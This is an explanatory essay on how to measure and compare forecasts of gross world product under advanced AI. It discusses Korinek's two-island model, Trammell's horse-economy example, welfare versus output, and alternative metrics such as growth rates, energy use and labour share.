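In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's 2021 report, Korinek begins by asking "growth in what?" GDP counts only final goods, which include investments such as a server farm. The electricity and maintenance that keep an AI system running are mostly inputs to other production, so they do not add to GDP separately.

Korinek imagines two islands that trade with each other. Humans live on one and sell oil, using technology that barely improves. AIs live on the other and sell services, using technology that doubles in power every year. The humans enjoy these services but spend only a small part of their income on them, and they pay more for energy each year because the AIs buy it too. Human GDP rises modestly while AI GDP almost doubles every year, and this could continue indefinitely. If AI made energy scarce enough, human GDP could even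 fall.

He considered this one of his central scenarios for advanced AI. In his later work with McKelvey, he measures the second island directly. He counts electricity and human labour as its imports, AI services as its exports, and model training as investment. The table of the AI sector uses this definition.

A forecast of gross world product needs a rule about whose output it counts. Suppose that in 2100 the human economy produces $950 trillion and an AI economy produces 99 times as much for its own use. Two forecasters who expect this same future could give $950 trillion if they count only the human economy, or $95,000 trillion if they count both. None of the forecasts in the common table includes a separate AI economy, and Davidson's models treat AI as a source of output for the ordinary economy.

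Even by the present rules, much of a fast-growing economy's output would not reach consumers. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, people consume only 44 percent of output, and the rest is invested in machines. This lowers the level of consumption but not its long-run growth rate, which is still 18 percent a year.

### Why a huge GWP need not mean huge welfare

In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell imagines an economy that produces only horses, which people can ride, milk and use for their skins. A million horses are 200,000 times the output of five, but no number of horses would give someone the life of a middle-class American today. Without new goods, output can rise without limit while wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

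Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. After allowing for population growth, income per person would double about 2.9 times by 2100 if output grew 3 percent a year, and about 11.6 times under the Metaculus median forecast. On the economists' assumption, the gain in wellbeing would be four times as large under the Metaculus forecast, although output would be more than 400 times as large. O'Neill and colleagues cite researchers in "post-growth" economics who claim that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met.

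The gain also depends on who gets the income. If a few owners of machines receive most of it, average income is a poor guide to what most people receive, and Korinek warns that living standards could decline even after AI has transformed the economy. GDP can understate a gain because many people use AI services without paying, and revenue figures don't count that use.

### Other ways to compare the forecasts

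Growth rates avoid most of the difficulties with units. The largest finite figure for 2100 in the common table is about 90 million times the smallest. These two figures correspond to average growth of 30 percent and 1.65 percent a year from 2025 to 2100. Readers can also check a growth forecast against new data each year, rather than waiting decades to check a forecast for 2100.

A growth rate implies a level of output in 2100 only if we know how long it lasts, and even "30 percent a year" is ambiguous. Trammell points out that 25 years at that rate make an economy about 700 times as large if growth compounds once a year, and about 1,800 times as large if it compounds continuously. Growth rates also depend on the same price indexes as levels do, so new and fast-improving goods cause the same problems for both.

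Doubling times are easier to picture, and they make an acceleration obvious. A world economy that doubles in four years is growing outside its historical range. But a question about a single doubling leaves out what happens afterwards. If growth were otherwise ordinary, gross world product in 2100 would be about the same whether one extra doubling took four years or forty.

Energy use can be measured without a price index, and it has physical limits that a forecaster can calculate. It would also include activity on Korinek's AI island that GDP leaves out. But the energy needed to produce a dollar of output changes over time. In the US AI sector, electricity costs rose fivefold in two years while computing capacity rose tenfold. Energy use could also grow quickly with little benefit to people, or slowly while new goods transformed their lives.

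Another approach is to measure how much of production still needs people. Trammell traces each dollar spent on a product back through its suppliers to see how much goes to labour and how much to the owners of capital. If all of it went to capital, machines could make the product without human work anywhere in the supply chain. For semiconductors, the split is about half and half and has barely changed. The detailed data come out only every five years, though, and companies could automate a great deal between releases.
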